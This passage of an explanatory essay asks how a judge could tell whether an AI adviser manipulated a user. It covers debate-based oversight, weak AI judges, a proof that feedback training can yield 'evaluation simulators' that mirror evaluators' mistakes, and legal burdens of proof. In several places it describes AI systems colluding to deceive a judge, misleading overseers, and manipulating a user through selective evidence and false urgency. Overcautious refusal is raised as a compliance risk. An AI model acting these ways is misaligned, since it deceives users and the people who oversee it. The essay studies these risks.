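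Engels and colleagues then modelled a chain of supervision, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. The whole chain fails if any step fails. With a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, debate succeeded 51.7% of the time. Oversight succeeded far less often in the other three games they tested, and all the rates fell further as the gap widened. These figures assume that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. One side might also be easier to argue for, whether or not it is true.

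Debate seems to help most when the judge is weak. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges decided whether answers to 976 programming problems were correct. With a judge from a smaller size class than the debaters, debate beat consultancy by 0.140 on an F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts. When a judge as large as the debaters read the same transcripts, the lead shrank to 0.033. The stronger judge could already assess most answers by itself, so it needed a critic less.

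*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a similar result in training, where an AI judge's verdicts served as the reward. The researchers weakened the judge and compared three formats. The judge saw only the model's answer, the answer and an opponent's reply, or the answer, the reply and a rebuttal. Each extra turn helped, and with the rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a model nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge trained without it.

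Debate does not help every weak judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated before human non-experts and a range of AI judges, from small open models to GPT-5.2. Debate corrected the humans' judgements but not those of the weaker models. This conflicts with the programming and training experiments, where weaker AI judges gained the most, though the difference in tasks may explain the conflict. The 2026 result suggests that a panel of ordinary people who hear both sides may judge Mara's adviser better than a small AI model would.

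Thorough arguments can also sway AI judges. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested how often language models abandoned an answer after a user disagreed. Rebuttals with more reasoning changed more answers, whether or not the reasoning was correct, although the models were less likely to give up an answer that had been right. Casual, confident rebuttals persuaded the models most often (84.5%) but were among the least likely to turn wrong answers into right ones (17.1%). The paper recommends having the model evaluate the disagreement in a new session. An AI that helps the judge should therefore read the log as an outsider and not argue with the adviser.

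The same weakness in people could make models more convincing without making them more correct. Companies usually give a language model further training, often by rewarding answers that people approve of. Hackenburg and colleagues found that when they gave models of different sizes the same further training, the larger ones made more accurate claims, but this pattern did not hold for models with their developers' own further training. More than 30% of the claims made by GPT-4.5, one of the more persuasive models, were inaccurate, about the same rate as for a far smaller model that the researchers had trained. The researchers did not test the effect of rewarding approval alone, so other differences between the models could explain these results.

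In all these experiments, the researchers could tell whether an answer or claim was correct, but there is no answer key for whether somebody manipulated Mara. The judge could hold a debate between one AI that accuses the adviser and another that defends it, but nobody has shown how often he would be right.

### Why feedback can't guarantee an honest answer

The judge might instead train a capable AI to answer honestly and ask it whether Mara was manipulated. He would give it cases that people had already settled, such as version C after somebody had called the buyer, and reward it for correct answers. Then he would ask it about cases that no person could settle.

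Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that this kind of training can't guarantee honesty, even if every reward is correct. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it reports what the system considers most likely. A capable enough system with enough information will be truthful whenever it is honest, so rewarding true answers seems sensible.

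A model that says what is true and a model that says what the evaluator would conclude can give the same answers in training. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind an evaluation simulator. In their example, engineers train a model to say whether code is correct, and it gets every label right in training. This doesn't show what it will do when a fault is too subtle for the engineers to notice. An honest model would report the fault, while an evaluation simulator would say the code is fine because the engineers would think so.

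The table applies this to the judge's assistant.

| Case | Honest answer to "was she manipulated?" | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented deadline that the judge has checked | Yes | Yes |
| Fair hearing that the judge has checked | No | No |
| Flawed argument that is too difficult for the judge | Yes | No |

Training can cover only the first two rows, where the answers agree. The judge needs help with the third.

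Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable system that the training produces will be an evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward than reporting the truth. This would apply to an assistant that learned from judges who consistently mistook confident arguments for good ones. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

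The second result says "may" because it depends on the training method having no preference between systems that perform equally well in training. The proof doesn't say how often a dishonest system would result, and real training methods may favour one kind over the other for reasons that nobody yet understands. The proof also assumes the following:

- The system is robustly capable, meaning that it would adapt its behaviour perfectly to any change in its surroundings.
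- The reward depends only on things the developers can observe.
- The system and the developers divide the world into the same set of variables, and each question asks for the value of one of them.
- The evaluator gives its honest best guess, based on an accurate model of the world.

Some of these assumptions favour the developers. The researchers call the last one overly optimistic, and the third leaves out the possibility that a very capable system uses concepts that people don't have. That matters for Mara's case because people don't all define the variable "manipulated" in the same way. The assumption of perfect capability is different. No existing system meets it, so the first result may not hold exactly for real systems.

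The judge can reduce the problem by finding ways to observe things he currently can't. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, with the operator's files, the judge could see evidence he would otherwise only suspect the adviser of hiding. But the researchers doubt that anyone will ever observe every fact of interest.

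Another possibility is to train on more than behaviour. Two systems that give the same answers may work differently inside, and the researchers hope that tools for inspecting a model's internals could provide feedback that separates them. They don't offer a method, and until somebody does, an assistant's record on settled cases is weak evidence about a case that only the assistant can understand. In Christiano's story, people investigating a warning can ask auditors that always reassure them, or more sceptical ones that always find a problem but can't demonstrate it, and nobody can tell which warnings are real.

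## Reaching a verdict when the tests disagree

The judge now has several results for Mara's case, each unreliable in a different way. The table compares them, assuming that Mara had asked for help making up her mind and that the judge could check everything he needed to.

| Test | Version A: all the evidence | Version B: true but selected | Version C: guilt and false urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process test | Passes | Passes on pressure and accuracy, fails on tracking the evidence | Fails |
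| Outcome test, Mara looking back | Endorses | Probably endorses until she hears what the adviser left out | Probably rejects the method, may keep the belief |
| Outcome test, Mara in advance | Endorses | Rejects | Rejects |
| Counterfactual test, against no contact | Moved 53 points | Moved 53 points | Moved 53 points |
| Counterfactual test, against a neutral source | Moved 0 points | Moved 42 points | Moved 53 points |
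| Examination of the influencer | Clears it, unless it was honest only because honesty worked | Finds one-sided selection | Finds the invented deadline |

### What the disagreements suggest

In version A, the adviser moved Mara's belief 53 points compared with no contact, but it passes almost every other test. Good teachers also change people's minds a great deal, so the judge should use the comparison with no contact mainly to rule cases out. If Mara would have reached 83% by fair means without the adviser, it probably didn't change her belief, even if it tried to.

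Version B passes the tests based only on the information Mara received, but fails those that compare that information with what the adviser left out. When an adviser passes a test that uses less information and fails one that uses more, the judge should usually follow the second.

In version C, the full evidence might happen to support the belief that the lie produced. The judge has to decide separately whether the adviser broke the rule and whether the belief needs correcting. In that case, the adviser still broke the rule, and Mara should hear that the deadline was false, but nobody needs to talk her out of her estimate.

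Sometimes the process test fails but the person would still accept the result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her from returning. It seems plausible that Irving did nothing wrong on balance, though it would have been better to find another way. Tonya's endorsement matters here because she chose the goal before Irving manipulated her, whereas Mara had chosen no goal that the adviser could claim to serve.

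### Three rules for combining results

The strictest rule counts a change of belief as a violation if it fails any test. Rudinow, who described the man on the water tower, defined manipulation similarly, as influence through either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. People who think that interfering with a mind is a grave wrong would favour this rule, as would anyone who expects a clever influencer to pass most of the tests. But it would forbid a lot of honest teaching, including the simplified explanations and the statistics course mentioned earlier.

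Under the most lenient rule, a changed belief counts as manipulated only if it fails every test. Goodin's definition comes close, since it requires both deception and a conflict with the target's putative will. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan likewise describes manipulation as part deception and part coercion. Operators would like this rule, as would people who fear a panel that polices opinions. But it would clear the adviser in version B as soon as Mara said she was happy with it. It also has trouble with simple cases, since someone can misdirect a person without pressuring her, or pressure her without deceiving her.

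A third rule relies mainly on one test and uses the others to corroborate it. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published in November 2026, combines this rule with the strict rule. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the draft lists practices that are automatically unfair, including fake notifications and false claims about a product's availability. It also prohibits misleading and aggressive practices and any breach of its digital fairness rules. Separately, a practice is generally unfair if the trader falls short of professional standards *and* the practice is likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour.

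The draft covers commercial decisions, so it would not protect Mara's opinion about a council vote. But a similar rule for opinions like hers would cover the invented deadline by its list alone. Version B resembles the draft's category of misleading omission, in which a trader leaves out material information and so makes a different decision likely.

The words "likely" and "average" would also help a judge who can't find out what Mara would have believed otherwise. He would only have to show what the adviser's methods tend to do to people like her, which an experiment can measure. In the earlier example, 60% of people favoured the sale after talking to the adviser and 50% after reading the same facts in a plain document. On balance, the adviser's methods won over about ten more people in every hundred, though nobody can say whether Mara was one of them.

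Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, gives a practical argument for lists in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). She points out that existing law often already prohibited deceptive design, but that making regulators prove unfairness through complex assessments did little to stop it. Influencers can still invent tactics that aren't on a list, so the draft lets the Commission add deceptive designs without new legislation (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal.

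The protection forbids certain methods, so it makes sense to start with the process test, including the check on how the influencer selected its evidence. The counterfactual test can then show whether the method made a difference, and an objection from Mara would support a finding of manipulation.

### How often a flag is right

The risk in each rule depends on how common violations are. Suppose 2% of the belief changes a judge examines are violations, and a test catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 changes, the test flags 160 of the 200 violations and 490 of the other 9,800 changes. Only 160 of the 650 flagged cases, about 25%, are violations.

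If a second test with the same error rates also flags the case, and the two tests are independent, the probability of a violation rises to about 84%. But real tests often share a weakness. If bills go up after the sale, Mara may be angry enough to disown her belief and to insist that she would never have held it without the adviser. Her anger would then affect both the outcome test and the counterfactual test. Suppose the second test wrongly flags 40% of the honest cases that the first one wrongly flagged, and catches 90% of the violations that the first one caught. The probability of a violation after two flags would then be only about 42%.

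The next table applies the original rates to three independent tests under each rule. The last column shows the results if a capable influencer foresees the tests and cuts each one's detection rate to 10%.

| Rule | Violations caught, of 200 | Honest changes condemned, of 9,800 | Chance that a condemned case is a violation | Violations caught at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure condemns | 198 | 1,398 | 12% | 54 |
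| Lead test plus at least one other | 154 | 48 | 76% | 4 |
| All three must fail | 102 | 1 | 99% | Fewer than 1 |

The middle rule looks best against an ordinary influencer, unless one kind of error is much worse than the other. The two more lenient rules catch almost no capable influencers. The strict rule still catches about a quarter of their violations, but it wrongly flags about 26 honest changes of belief for each violation it catches.

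Passing a test also becomes nearly worthless as evidence. If the test catches 80% of violations, a pass lowers the probability of a violation from 2% to 0.4%. If it catches 10%, a pass lowers the probability only to 1.9%. Mara would probably be reassured if a judge announced that the adviser had passed, but she would have learned almost nothing.

All these figures assume the invented 2% rate, but the true rate depends on how cases reach the judge. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for false beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300. If violations were that rare among the cases a regulator screened, a single flag would be right about 1% of the time. If 30% of the cases people complained about were violations, a flag on one of those cases would be right about 87% of the time. The rate may also change over time. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or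 severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers could not tell whether the assistant had changed or a different mix of people was giving ratings.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence leaves the question open, the result depends on who has to prove their case. English courts have long faced this problem with gifts from people to those they trusted, under the doctrine of undue influence. As Estates Gazette summarises the rule from a 2001 House of Lords decision, the person complaining has to show two things:

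- she trusted the recipient, or the recipient had gained control over her;
- the transaction calls for an explanation, because the relationship doesn't readily account for it.

The burden then moves to the recipient, who has to show that the giver was freely exercising an independent will.

The giver's approval at the time may not be enough. *Hammond v Osborn and Another*, a 2002 Court of Appeal case, concerned a gift so large that it created a substantial tax bill. Despite a finding that the gift was spontaneous and that nobody had pressed the giver, the recipient still had to show that the giver had made it after full, free and informed thought. In a later case, described in Maitland Chambers' *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors (2013)*, a woman had transferred over 90% of her estate to someone she relied on for help with her finances, and the court noted that nobody had given her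 independent advice.

Under the doctrine, courts can also step in without finding that the recipient did anything wrong. The Hammond judgment, on BAILII, quotes an 1887 ruling that they do so on grounds of public policy, to prevent the abuse of trust. The giver need not have lost anything either, according to a passage from the 2001 decision quoted in 33 Bedford Row's *Undue Influence*, although disputes seldom arise over harmless transactions.

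These cases concern property, so applying them to beliefs is only an analogy, but it fits Mara quite well. She trusted the adviser for three weeks on a question she had asked it to help with. Her 53-point shift calls for an explanation if it suits the operator and the evidence in the log doesn't justify it. The operator would then have to show that she reached her view after informed thought, and her satisfaction alone would not prove that. The test requires both trust and a shift that calls for explanation, because if trust were enough, doctors and teachers would have to defend themselves whenever they changed somebody's mind.

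The usual reason for putting the burden on the trusted party is the other person's vulnerability. The National Archives' *De Wind v Wedge* gives this as the historical reason why fiduciaries (people who must act in someone else's interests, such as trustees) have to prove that they did so. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers of AI assistants can owe such duties too. They control a system that people come to rely on over time, and users can't see the training data or check that the system is serving them. On his account, the relationship becomes fiduciary because the assistant presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it. The developer can breach these duties without harming anyone.

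Lange assigns the duties to whoever has the relevant control. The operator should answer for the bias in Mara's adviser if it came from the operator's instructions, but the developer should answer for it if a copy without instructions shows the same bias.

European consumer advocates want a similar shift. *Digital Fairness for Consumers*, published by the consumer federation BEUC, warns that the knowledge gap between providers of complex AI systems and everyone else makes enforcement nearly impossible unless the rules on proof change. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) recommend that traders should have to show that their designs don't exploit this gap. The legal scholars they quote in support would shift the burden only where something indicates an unfair practice. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the Commission also consulted on a limited shift,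 for cases where it is disproportionately difficult to get information from the trader.

The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objects that reversing the burden would encourage "defensive over-compliance". This worry is serious for an adviser, because an operator that had to justify every large change of opinion might make its system refuse to discuss the sale, or recite both sides too blandly to be informative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that efforts to reduce manipulation could make AI systems less useful. These risks are a good reason to shift the burden only after some sign of trouble, as courts do in undue influence cases.

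The case for placing a heavier burden of proof on more capable influencers is strong, because the judge's tests work worst on them. But shifting the burden can achieve very little if the judge only asks which side is more likely to be right. After a single flag, the probability of a violation is 25%, so the operator could win by pointing out that most flagged cases are innocent. A capable adviser could also write a better explanation of its conduct than an honest but ordinary adviser could.

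The judge should therefore ask the operator for records made at the time, such as the adviser's searches, its drafts and what its training rewarded. Suppose 90% of honest operators can produce complete records and only 30% of manipulative ones can, because the rest have deleted something. Failing to produce them would multiply the odds of a violation by seven. One flag and missing records would raise the probability to about 70%. If the adviser had passed a weak test, missing records would still raise it from 1.9% to about 12%. This works only if operators can't forge the records and know in advance that they must keep them, so a third party should hold a copy.

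### Findings and remedies that fit the doubt

A judge who can only condemn or acquit has to treat 26% as 0% and 74% as 100%. He could instead report a degree, such as no sign of manipulation, an unexplained change, a probable violation, or an established one. This suits Cohen's view that manipulation is a matter of degree, although the judge's uncertainty about the facts is a separate reason to grade the finding. He should also state how likely the tests were to catch a violation by this particular influencer, since finding no sign of manipulation means much less after a weak test than after a strong one.

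Remedies can vary in the same way. Let *b* be the good a remedy does if there was a violation and *c* the harm it does if there wasn't. The remedy is worth using when the probability of a violation is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). The table uses invented values.

| Remedy | Harm if the adviser was honest | Good if it was not | Worth using above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Mara how the adviser chose its evidence | 1 | 30 | 3% |
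| Give her the opposing case | 1 | 15 | 6% |
| Ask her to wait a month before acting | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Announce that the operator broke the rule | 60 | 20 | 75% |

One flag, at 25%, would justify the first three remedies, because if the judge is wrong, Mara has lost some time and gained some information. Announcing a violation would need something like two independent flags, because an operator's reputation is hard to restore if the announcement is wrong. Disclosure and delay can weaken a belief that depended on a trick, but they don't reliably remove it (see the section on asking people about changed beliefs).

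If a capable adviser passes a weak test, the probability is 1.9%, too low to trigger any of these remedies. The least burdensome ones therefore have to apply by default, before anyone suspects anything. Consumer law offers some models. In the EU, people can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. The draft Digital Fairness Act would also require an AI agent that buys things for people to disclose any conflict of interest with the merchant and get the consumer's confirmation, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). Neither rule requires proof that anyone behaved badly. Mara's adviser could likewise be required to disclose who pays it and what they want, and to include the best opposing evidence whenever it discusses a contested public question.

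Companies can use standard remedies as an excuse for manipulation. Domínguez de Olazábal makes this criticism of the draft's rules on addictive features such as autoplay, which mostly require companies to provide an off switch. She compares them to cookie banners, which companies turned into an obstacle course, and insists that an off switch must never become a defence for manipulation. Similarly, a first-day notice that the adviser "may present selected information" should not spare the operator a finding of manipulation in version B, because Mara would still have to find the missing towns herself.

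When the problem lies in the operator's aims, the remedy should address those aims. Lange uses a distinction from fiduciary law between eliminating a conflict of loyalty, neutralising it and ceasing the activity. In the case of the adviser that was honest only because honesty worked, the operator could stop rewarding support for the sale, have someone independent choose the evidence, or stop advising people on the question. None of these remedies would require Mara to change her mind.

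A judge who tries to correct a belief is also influencing it. If he pressed Mara to return to 30%, or showed her only the towns where bills rose, he would be doing what he accused the adviser of. He should limit himself to giving her information and time, and log what he tells her. Waiting can also affect the outcome, because a month's delay may take her past the council vote. If the vote can't move, he should skip the wait and leave the decision to her.
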